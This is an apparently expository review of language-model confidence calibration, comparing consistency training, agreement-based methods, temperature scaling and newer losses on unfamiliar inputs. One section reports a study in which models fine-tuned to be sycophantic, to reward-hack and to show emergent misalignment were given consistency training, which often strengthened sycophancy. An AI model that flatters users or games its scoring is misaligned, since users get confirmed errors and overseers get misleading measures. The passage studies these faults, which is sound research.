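Steyvers and colleagues then trained on all three datasets together and tested on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MetaMedQA) and law (LegalBench). They also trained the model to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. The table compares training on stated confidence alone with training on both tasks.

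| Measure and data | Before | Stated confidence only | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, TruthfulQA | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| ECE, MetaMedQA | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| ECE, LegalBench | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| AUROC, TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| AUROC, MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| AUROC, LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Ranking improved on all three new datasets, but calibration improved on only two. Training worsened calibration on TruthfulQA, where the original model was already fairly well calibrated. The relationship between agreement and accuracy differs between datasets, so a mapping learned on one set of questions may be wrong for another.

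Training a model to state better confidence did not make it better at comparing two questions, or vice versa. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns the two as separate skills. Training on both tasks improved stated confidence for GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B, but the Llama model was slightly worse at comparing questions than when it was trained on comparisons alone.

### Agreement first, then a few labels

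If a model can learn ranking from agreement and calibration from labels, training on a large amount of agreement data might reduce the number of labels needed. EliCal, the method in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, uses this idea. It adds LoRA weights and a small output layer to a language model whose original weights stay fixed. The added parts use the question to predict, before the model answers, how likely the answer is to be right.

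The predictor first learns from more than 560,000 factual questions how often 20 sampled answers agree with the model's standard answer. It then learns the model's actual accuracy from only 1,000 questions with known answers. Both stages use squared error. The table gives the average AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B on five datasets from the training mixture and five new ones.

| Training signal | Training datasets | New datasets |
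|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | 0.712 | 0.697 |
| 1,000 labels only | 0.734 | 0.773 |
| Agreement, then 1,000 labels | 0.844 | 0.845 |
| 560,000 labels only | 0.862 | 0.858 |

With 1,000 labels, EliCal reached about 98% of the AUROC achieved by labelling every question. The new datasets resembled the training data: both consisted of free-form factual questions, often based on Wikipedia. MMLU's multiple-choice questions were a harder test of transfer, and on these EliCal ranked answers better than a predictor trained on labels alone, even when that predictor had all 560,000 labels.

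The labels were essential where agreement predicted correctness poorly. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, agreement among 20 samples had an AUROC of 0.554. The predictor reached 0.821 after the second stage, which trained it on 1,000 labels. A predictor trained on those labels alone reached 0.762, so the first stage also helped.

EliCal's average AUROC was 0.844 whether the first stage used two or 20 samples per question. Two samples give only a very rough estimate of consistency for any single question, but the errors largely average out over hundreds of thousands of questions.

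### One extra sample per question

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) uses this averaging with far fewer questions and no labels. Its method, BASC, samples one answer and then a second to compare with it. The outcome B is 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't.

Suppose there are 100 questions for which a new sample would repeat the first answer 70% of the time. Any one comparison gives only 0 or 1, but about 70 of the 100 will be 1. More generally, if S is the true rate of agreement and U is any score computed from the first answer,

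E[B | U] = E[S | U]

A model that predicts B from U therefore learns the average rate of agreement at each value of U. U can be an existing confidence score, such as the average token probability, or a new score learned from the model's internal state. BASC then fits isotonic regression to separate comparisons. After that, each new question needs only one response.

BASC is a recalibration method, not a training loss, because it never changes the language model's weights. Like entropy matching in self-training, it works on unlabelled questions, but it uses agreement as a substitute for correctness.

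Zollo and colleagues tested it on 36 combinations of reasoning model and dataset, with 400 unlabelled questions each. The last column of the table gives the average ECE when they fitted the method on one language or dataset and tested it on another.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | ECE after a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.197 | 0.222 | 0.655 | 0.175 |
| BASC on token probabilities | 0.069 | 0.167 | 0.647 | 0.134 |
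| BASC with a learned score | 0.083 | 0.162 | 0.685 | 0.110 |
| Agreement among 100 samples per test question | 0.090 | 0.125 | 0.836 | 0.074 |
| Learned score, with correctness labels | 0.051 | 0.147 | 0.732 | not reported |

With one extra sample per question, BASC cut ECE by more than half. It was much worse at ranking than taking 100 samples of every test question, which would take far too much computation for most uses. The learned score was also better calibrated on new data. When Zollo and colleagues moved between two mathematics datasets, its ECE was 0.095, compared with 0.101 for the uncorrected token probabilities and 0.140 for BASC on token probabilities.

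They also prove that BASC's confidence approaches the true rate of agreement as the number of questions grows. The proof does not cover correctness. If C is the stated confidence and Z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|

More data can reduce the first term on the right, the error in predicting agreement, but unlabelled data cannot reduce the second, the gap between agreement and accuracy. Consistent with this, agreement among 100 samples had an ECE of 0.037 on mathematics and 0.144 on factual and science questions, while BASC had an ECE of 0.046 on mathematics and 0.119 on factual and science questions.

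### When a model repeats the same mistake

If a model gives the same wrong answer in nine of ten samples, training on raw agreement teaches it to state 90% confidence in that answer. Its stated confidence then more accurately reflects how often it gives the answer, but misleads anyone who relies on the answer.

Mapping agreement to accuracy reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. If the common answer is right on six of ten such questions, the mapped target is 60%. The average Brier score improves from 0.33 to 0.24, but the four wrong answers still get the same confidence as the six right ones. Separating them would require information beyond the level of agreement.

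Repeated errors of this kind are common on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers from three OpenAI models. Fifty-three people in a graduate computer science course had collected the answers, with 50 samples per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and from a mathematics competition.

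GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples on 77% of the GPQA cases. In 48% of those high-agreement cases, the answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement on 62% of the same cases, and 36% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate overall (52% against 48%), so the larger model's greater consistency did not reflect greater knowledge. In a separate comparison, chain-of-thought reduced the error rate among GPT-4.1 mini's high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%.

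GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and does not reason at length before answering, so these figures may not apply to the leading models of late 2026. Ding also ran a small check on three Claude models, using 48 GPQA questions with ten samples each. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, reaching 80% agreement on 88% of questions, but 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong. Some GPQA questions seem to have ambiguous or incorrect answer keys, which would make the models look worse than they are.

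Part of the agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content across orders only 35% of the time, and GPT-4.1's 56%. A model that tends to pick a certain letter will give consistent answers as long as the order stays the same. Sampling across reordered or reworded questions should expose some of this false agreement, which is a reason to combine the first two uses of consistency.

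Asking a different model does not fully solve the problem either. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 questions (71%) that both got wrong. They would have matched on about 38% by chance, given how often each model chose each wrong letter.

These findings are compatible with the good calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found in base models that answered directly, because the models in Ding's audit had all been trained further. Raw agreement is therefore a safer target before instruction tuning than after it, but most people use instruction-tuned models.

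### How consistency training can entrench bad behavior

Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether consistency training can reinforce other kinds of stable fault. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in four ways, then applied seven types of consistency training. They measured misbehavior, not calibration, but one of the faults, sycophancy, closely resembles a repeated error. In this study, sycophancy meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem, such as agreeing that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8.

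Training reduced sycophancy in only 25% of runs and usually increased it. It reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, in 63% of runs, and emergent misalignment, a broad tendency to cause harm after narrow training on bad advice, in 72%. Reliance on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews fell in about half the runs, as it would by chance.

The proposed explanation is that consistency training reinforces behavior that stays the same across samples and prompts, and weakens behavior that varies. The sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while the reward hacking took many forms. One method trained the model to have the same internal activations with and without a misleading cue in the prompt. It cut reward hacking by an average of 55 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 19. The models were already sycophantic without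 the cue, so training them to match that behavior did not reduce sycophancy. Earlier studies had found that this kind of training did reduce it, but they started with ordinary models whose replies to neutral prompts were usually sound.

The consistency objective may not cause all these effects. Fine-tuning a model on one of its own replies to each prompt reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment in a similar share of runs. But this left sycophancy almost unchanged, while methods that selected or revised replies increased it by about 4 to 8 points. Instruction tuning also seemed to limit the increase in sycophancy. In Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 20 points in the base versions and had almost no average effect in the instruction-tuned ones.

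By analogy, consistency training should help calibration when errors are unstable, and it may strengthen stable errors. No experiment here tests this directly, but it fits the example of the repeated wrong answer.

### The case for consistency objectives

Pres and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training can amplify sycophancy, but argue that developers should use it much more widely. Their main reason is that ordinary training scores each answer separately, and some failures are visible only when one compares answers. For example, a reply that agrees with the user may look reasonable until the same model agrees with another user who holds the opposite view.

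They accept that training on single answers could produce consistent models if the data covered enough situations, but point out that developers have already used much of the available text and these failures persist. They also argue that a single framework would let researchers share methods across problems now treated separately. In this framework, stated confidence is the model's description of itself, and calibration means that the description matches the model's behavior.

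These methods guard against trivial or wrong agreement by training with the ordinary loss alongside the consistency penalty. This works where correct answers are available. On unlabelled questions, neither loss penalises a mistake that the model repeats consistently. EliCal's results suggest that a few labels can still help on questions outside the labelled set, at least when those questions are similar to the labelled ones.

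Their framework also covers relations other than sameness, which makes it better at handling repeated errors. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to the claim that a drug is safe for children and 50% to the claim that it is not. If it repeats both numbers every time, sampling and rewording won't reveal a problem. But exactly one of the claims is true, so their probabilities should add up to 100%, and a penalty on the extra 30 points would expose the error. The penalty would not show which number to change, since 80% and 20% add up to 100%, and so do 50% and 50%. Choosing between them still takes evidence about the drug.

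## Do these losses beat temperature scaling on unfamiliar inputs?

On familiar inputs, temperature scaling often matches or beats the losses meant to replace it, and it takes almost no compute. The best remaining reason to change the loss is that a temperature fitted on one kind of question may fail on another. Developers can't collect labelled examples of every kind of question in advance, because people ask language models about almost anything.

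### Three meanings of OOD performance

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different domain, task or source than the data used for training or for fitting the correction. Papers use "OOD performance" for three separate properties:

- Calibration on the new domain: confidence still matches accuracy.
- Discrimination on the new domain: right answers still get higher confidence than wrong ones.
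- Detection of the new domain: the model is less confident about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones.

A model can detect unfamiliar questions without being well calibrated on them or separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model gives every legal question 20% confidence and every familiar question more than that, and it gets 60% of the legal questions right. Its confidence detects legal questions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Within the legal questions, its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones, so that AUROC is 0.5, and its ECE is 0.40. A model that knows law as well as its training subjects should be just as confident about it, so it would score poorly as a detector.

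The out-of-distribution results for the losses covered so far are hard to compare because the studies measured different things. Mukhoti and colleagues mostly tested whether focal loss helps detect unfamiliar images, and in 2022 Xiao and colleagues did the same with text. UA-CLM's transfer tests measured discrimination, while the self-training study and CALIBER measured both discrimination and calibration.

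### Why a fitted temperature goes wrong

Suppose a model answers questions with two options, and on every familiar question the logit of its preferred option is 4 higher than the other's. Its confidence is then 98%, but it is right only 80% of the time. A temperature of 2.9 shrinks the gap to about 1.4 and lowers the confidence to 80%, which matches the model's accuracy.

The model then moves to a harder domain, where it is right 55% of the time but its leads barely change:

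| | Familiar questions | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Lead before correction | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 55% |
| Confidence, uncorrected | 98% | 98% |
| Confidence, temperature of 2.9 | 80% | 79% |
| Confidence, temperature of 18.9 | 55% | 55% |

The temperature that worked on the familiar questions leaves the model 24 points overconfident in the new domain, compared with 43 points without any correction. The new domain needs a temperature of 18.9, which would make the model 25 points underconfident on the familiar questions.

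A more flexible correction would not solve this. Let a_old(s) be the accuracy of answers with score s on familiar questions and a_new(s) their accuracy in the new domain. A perfect correction, whether a temperature or a spline, assigns the confidence a_old(s), so its error in the new domain is

|a_new(s) − a_old(s)|

More data from familiar domains can't reduce this error. A training loss could, but only by changing the scores so that the top answer's lead over the others shrinks in domains where the model is less accurate. A loss that just lowers confidence everywhere will look robust on a harder domain but do badly on an easier one.

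Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, tested temperature scaling on four sets of factual questions. When they fitted a temperature on one set and used it on another, ECE was on average 0.089 higher, and at worst 0.216 higher, than when they fitted and tested on the same set. They also attribute this to the temperature fitting the accuracy of the data it came from, since accuracy differs between datasets.

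### Early tests on shifted data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) built a large benchmark in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* to measure how a change in the data affects the accuracy and calibration of classifiers. They knew of no earlier rigorous comparison on that scale.

In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) tested BERT and RoBERTa on common-sense reasoning, paraphrase detection and judging how sentences are logically related. For each task, they used familiar data and a harder dataset from another domain. Temperature scaling worked well on the familiar data, while label smoothing helped on the new domains.

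Label smoothing lowers confidence, which helps wherever accuracy falls. A temperature deliberately set higher than the familiar data requires might have helped in the same way, so this result may not support changing the loss, although it is often read that way. Like other results on encoders, it may not carry over to models that write text.

### What happens when both are used

The most direct test of whether a special loss still helps after correction comes from image classifiers. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks. They used real changes in the data instead of artificial noise. Examples include mammograms from a different scanner, tissue samples with a different stain, and wildlife photographs from other places.

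They compared cross-entropy with focal loss, label smoothing, a bonus for high entropy, and those last two combined. They set the strength of the smoothing and the bonus once, using familiar data, because a developer can't tune a loss on a shift that hasn't happened yet.

Without any correction, the combination of label smoothing and the entropy bonus performed best. It had the lowest ECE on the shifted images in seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score in six. On two tasks, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Label smoothing and the entropy bonus were each less reliable alone.

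After correction, no loss consistently beat cross-entropy. Roschewitz and colleagues conclude that developers who correct a model after training do not need a special loss. The same held when they started from large pretrained image models, which were better calibrated on shifted images than models trained from scratch, regardless of the correction method.

Adding photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the held-out images used to fit the temperature helped more than any change to the loss. About one texture image for every ten ordinary ones worked well. Temperature scaling with these images was the most consistent method on shifted data, and did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for such shifts. Adding distance-based temperatures, as Tomani and colleagues proposed, had mixed effects.

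The texture images probably help by raising the temperature, since no answer the classifier gives for them can be right. This would explain why they often made calibration worse on familiar images, and why they tended to hurt when several models' predictions were averaged, since averaging already lowers confidence.

### CALM: learning adjustments during training

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim that a training objective can beat temperature scaling on unfamiliar questions. Its method, CALM, changes temperature scaling in three ways.

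First, it replaces the single temperature with two numbers for every token k in the vocabulary, a multiplier d_k and a shift l_k. The token's score z_k becomes d_k z_k + l_k before softmax. Temperature scaling is the special case in which all the multipliers are equal and all the shifts are zero.

Second, it trains the model's weights together with these numbers. Third, it chooses the numbers by entropy, so this step needs no labels. The result is an optimization problem with two levels:

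maximize the average entropy on held-out inputs, over d and l

subject to: the weights minimize cross-entropy on the training data, given d and l

The lower level is meant to keep the model accurate, and the upper level to make it less confident. Solving this exactly would require second derivatives of the loss, which is impractical for billions of weights. CALM uses an approximation that needs only ordinary gradients:

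1. Hold d and l fixed and train a copy of the model for 20 steps on cross-entropy.
2. Compare the training loss of the current model with that of the copy. The gap estimates how far the current weights are from the best ones.
3. Change the weights, d and l in the direction that raises entropy. If this would not also close the gap fast enough, add a push towards lower training loss.

Jin and colleagues argue that as entropy rises, an overconfident model may pass through a point where its confidence matches its accuracy. The entropy objective doesn't indicate when to stop training, so whether training ends near that point depends on the settings.

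In theory, a fully flexible model could cancel any multipliers and shifts by changing its own scores. If the lower level were solved perfectly, the adjusted probabilities and their entropy would therefore be the same for every choice of d and l. The upper level can make a difference only because the model is limited or its training is incomplete, which may be one reason the results vary so much between runs.

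### CALM's results

The experiments used the same four chat models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, that Xiao and colleagues had used for calibration-aware fine-tuning. In the OOD test, Jin and colleagues trained the models on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses, and tested them on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and other subjects. In the familiar test, they trained the models on questions from the same collection as the test questions. The table gives ECE in percent.

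| Model | Before | OOD: temperature scaling | OOD: calibration-aware fine-tuning | OOD: CALM | Familiar: temperature scaling | Familiar: calibration-aware fine-tuning | Familiar: CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 17.8 | 25.1 | 17.1 | 10.5 | 2.2 | 24.1 | 17.5 |
| Vicuna-7B | 5.8 | 9.5 | 17.5 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 23.9 | 3.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.2 | 6.1 | 18.1 | 8.8 | 5.9 | 23.7 | 8.6 |
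| Mistral-7B | 33.5 | 27.4 | 20.4 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 24.5 | 25.3 |

Temperature scaling calibrated all four models better than CALM on familiar questions, but CALM calibrated three of them better on unfamiliar ones. CALM lowered Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6% and changed the other three models' accuracy by less than 3 percentage points.

The entropy objective alone did not produce these gains. As an ordinary penalty added to cross-entropy, it gave OOD errors of 14.3%, 4.8%, 13.9% and 21.0%. With one multiplier and one shift for the whole vocabulary, instead of separate ones for each token, Mistral's ECE was 31.4% and its accuracy stayed at 59.9%, so the per-token adjustments brought both the better calibration and the loss of accuracy.

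### How fair CALM's comparison was

Temperature scaling did unusually badly in the out-of-distribution test because the fitted temperatures were too low. They were 0.53 for Llama and 0.85 for Vicuna, which made two overconfident models even more confident. On the familiar data, the best temperatures were 2.18 and 1.42.

The paper does not state which data produced the low temperatures. It mentions multiple-choice questions made from Alpaca in which the right answer was always A and the other options were obviously wrong. The best temperature for such easy questions would be low. A developer could have ruled out temperatures below 1, a safeguard that Mattei and Loureiro mention. That would have left Llama's and Vicuna's confidence unchanged and reduced CALM's lead from 14.6 to 7.3 points for Llama and from 5.7 to 2.0 for Vicuna.

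The tuning also favoured CALM. Jin and colleagues tried 12 combinations of learning rates for each model in the OOD test and kept the one with the lowest ECE, provided accuracy stayed above 80% of its original value. The scores listed for this selection match the final results exactly, which suggests they chose the settings on the test questions. Calibration-aware fine-tuning was run with only one setting in the multiple-choice tests.

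That baseline also did far worse than in its own paper. Xiao and colleagues reported an ECE below 10% for each of the same four models on similar questions, but here it was about 24% for all four.

Choosing the best of many runs matters most when runs vary widely. Over three random seeds, CALM's OOD error was stable for Vicuna and OLMo, but it averaged 11.0% for Llama (standard deviation 8.5 points) and 14.9% for Mistral (standard deviation 12.1 points). Mistral's 8.2% in the table therefore came from a better-than-average run, though its average error is still much lower than the original 33.5%.

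A second test used free-form answers and did not include temperature scaling. The four models were trained on one set of factual questions, PopQA, and tested on another, TriviaQA. Confidence was the share of 20 samples that agreed in meaning. Averaged over the models, ECE was 8.5% before training, 6.7% with CALM and 11.1% with calibration-aware fine-tuning, this time with three settings per model. Each test had only 300 questions. If confidence were spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 6% by chance, so CALM's improvement could be noise.

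CALM may well improve robustness, since it lowered average ECE for all four models in the OOD test. But its advantage over a sensibly fitted temperature is uncertain, and it took about two hours of training per model, while temperature scaling took less than a minute. Jin and colleagues did not report AUROC or the Brier score, so it is unclear whether CALM ranks answers better or mainly lowers confidence.

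### Temperatures that depend on the input

A single temperature fitted on another domain is a weak baseline for testing a new loss on unfamiliar inputs. Several newer methods estimate how much correction an unfamiliar input needs without any labels from its domain.

*Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) trains a small network to predict a temperature from the language model's internal representation of a question. The network learns from labelled tasks by minimizing cross-entropy. For a new task, the method averages the network's predictions over a sample of unlabelled questions and uses that average as the temperature for the whole task.

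They tested it on the 57 subjects of MMLU with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, each time training on 56 subjects and testing on the one left out:

| Correction | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.260 | 0.191 |
| One temperature from the other subjects | 0.119 | 0.166 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 | 0.162 |
| Temperature from the test subject's own labels | 0.062 | 0.161 |

The last row shows the best that temperature scaling could do with full information. Thermometer came close to it without labels, but an ordinary temperature fitted on other subjects also removed most of the error. In CALM's experiments, by contrast, reusing a temperature fitted on other data made two models worse. MMLU's subjects all have the same format, so moving between them is a milder shift than going from Alpaca to multiple-choice questions.

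On BIG-bench, a more varied collection, any advantage Thermometer had over the borrowed temperature for the Llama model could be due to chance. For FLAN-T5-XL, Thermometer did better on 20 of 23 tasks. On MMLU, ordinary temperature scaling did as well as Thermometer once it had about 30 labelled questions from the new subject, so anyone who can label that many may not need a special method.

Adaptive temperature scaling (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*) predicts a separate temperature for every token. An extra layer takes the language model's final internal state and outputs the temperature. During fitting, the layer trains on ordinary cross-entropy if the model's most likely token is correct. If that token is wrong, the target is an equal probability for every token, which pushes the temperature up. Neither the language model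 nor its most likely token changes.

Like CALM, it was trained on Alpaca-style data, in this case with responses written by GPT-4, and tested on unfamiliar questions. The table gives ECE.

| Test | Llama 2 7B: none | Llama: one temperature | Llama: adaptive | Qwen 7B: none | Qwen: one temperature | Qwen: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
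| TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |

The single temperature did little here, probably because most tokens in an ordinary response are grammar and filler, which provide little information about how confident the model should be in a fact. The adaptive version was better in all six cases, though only slightly for Qwen on TriviaQA. It would have been a natural comparison for CALM, since it is used under the same kind of shift and does not change accuracy, but CALM's experiments did not include it.

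### Borrowing confidence from the base model

BaseCal, by Tan and colleagues, relies on base models often being better calibrated than the chat models made from them. The chat model generates an answer, and the base model then processes the question and answer. The confidence is the average probability the base model assigns to the answer's tokens.

This requires running a second model. A version that uses less compute trains a linear map from the chat model's final internal state to the base model's, then applies the base model's output layer. Training the map requires example questions but not their correct answers.

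For Llama 3.1 8B, the full method lowered ECE on TriviaQA from 0.173 to 0.031. It also lowered ECE on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine, but only from 0.453 to a still high 0.246. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory may explain the limit, since it concerns a base model's confidence in the meaning of its own answers, and here the base model evaluates another model's wording. Temperature scaling with labels from the same dataset had a lower ECE than the full method in 12 of 15 combinations of model and dataset.

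On unfamiliar datasets, a temperature fitted on a different dataset was probably still better calibrated than the lower-compute version of BaseCal, although its calibration deteriorated more. Tan and colleagues emphasize that this version's average ECE changed by only 0.0005 on unfamiliar datasets, while that of temperature scaling rose by 0.089. But temperature scaling started from a much lower error. For Llama 3.1 8B on the four sets of factual questions, ECE averaged 0.06 with a temperature fitted on the same dataset and 0.20 with the lower-compute version of BaseCal. Adding 0.089 to 0.06 gives about 0.15, which is still below 0.20.

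### Adapting while the model is in use

In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) keep training the model as questions arrive. Their method, SECL, trains the model so that its stated confidence follows its P(True), the probability it gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is correct.

Models tend to rate any answer they are shown as correct, so SECL also computes P(True) for several alternative answers and compares the chosen answer's value with theirs. It monitors the entropy of the model's output to detect changes in the type of question. After detecting a change, it trains on the next 50 questions, skipping those where the two kinds of confidence already agree. Each training target is at most 7.5 percentage points from the current stated confidence, which limits the harm from a bad signal.

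They tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions in a row from mathematics, MMLU, school science and TruthfulQA. The temperature in the table was fitted with labels from all four kinds of question, which SECL did not have. The last column is the Brier score from giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy.

| Model | ECE before | ECE, SECL | ECE, temperature scaling | AUROC before | AUROC, SECL | Brier, SECL | Brier, constant |
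|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.510 | 0.587 | 0.241 | 0.244 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.684 | 0.643 | 0.222 | 0.229 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.047 | 0.558 | 0.548 | 0.254 | 0.250 |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.047 | 0.600 | 0.521 | 0.251 | 0.223 |

SECL cut ECE by more than half without labels. But AUROC fell for three of the four models, and for Gemma and Phi, giving every answer the same confidence would have produced a better Brier score. On TruthfulQA, the three smaller models gave wrong answers higher confidence than right ones more often than not, with AUROC between 0.34 and 0.45. The P(True) score used to train SECL had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.82 on the same questions.

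Temperature scaling has a similar problem in this test. For the smaller Llama model, the best temperature was 17.6, which put every confidence between 44% and 56%. The model was right on 57.6% of the questions, so its ECE was low, at 0.047, but its AUROC was 0.504, about chance. Hedna and colleagues rightly object that a correction like this makes the confidence nearly useless. Their own results for Phi show that a training method can also lower ECE while making confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

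SECL's calibration depends on the order of the questions and on the signal it copies. With the four kinds of question in reverse order, its ECE was between 0.068 and 0.189. When it copied agreement among ten samples instead of P(True), the smaller Llama model's ECE rose to 0.432, which was much worse than before training. Reporting the P(True) score directly gave better ranking for all four models, with AUROC between 0.65 and 0.72, but it takes about six runs of the model per question.

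### What a fair comparison would include

Testing whether a loss gives better calibration than temperature scaling on unfamiliar inputs would involve training the same model with each loss, then evaluating each version on every new domain without correction, with temperature scaling, and with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) spline. Both corrections should be fitted only on held-out questions from familiar domains. Each loss should get the same number of hyperparameter settings to try, with the choice made on familiar data, and the same amount of training, since training less can improve calibration by itself.

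At least one of the new domains should be easier than the training data, because if all of them are harder, any method that lowers confidence will look robust. Fitting a temperature on each new domain's own labels, as Shen and colleagues did, would also help show how much of the remaining error comes from the domain shift.

Each test should report ECE, the KS error, AUROC and the Brier score, plus a separate AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The Brier score should appear next to the score for a constant confidence, which would have shown that the results for Gemma and Phi were weak. With 2,000 questions per domain, a perfectly calibrated model would have a KS error of up to about 0.014 by chance, so differences smaller than that would mean little.

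Published work covers only some of the combinations in this design. The table shows which ones appear to have results on new domains, using corrections fitted without labels from those domains.

| Training | Type of model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Image classifiers | yes | yes | yes |
| Focal loss, label smoothing, entropy bonus | Image classifiers | yes | yes | no |
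| Standard chat training | Language models | yes | yes | no |
| Focal loss | Language models | one small model | no | no |
| Label smoothing | Language models | yes | no | no |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning, CALM | Language models | yes | no | no |
| UA-CLM | Language models | ranking only | no | no |
| RLCR, CALIBER | Language models | yes | no | no |

The temperature scaling column has no results for language models trained with new losses. Papers usually compare a model trained with the new loss to the old model with temperature scaling, which tests whether the loss can replace temperature scaling. They rarely apply temperature scaling to the new model as well, which would test whether the loss adds anything. In the image study, no special loss kept its advantage when both models were temperature-scaled.

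None of these tests on language models uses the KS error. AUROC is more common, but mainly for methods that train a model to state its confidence or to distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones.

The teams that built these models could fill many of the empty cells without new training, because they have already run the models on unfamiliar questions. They would only need to fit a temperature and a spline on familiar held-out questions, apply both to the saved confidence scores, and report the four measures again.
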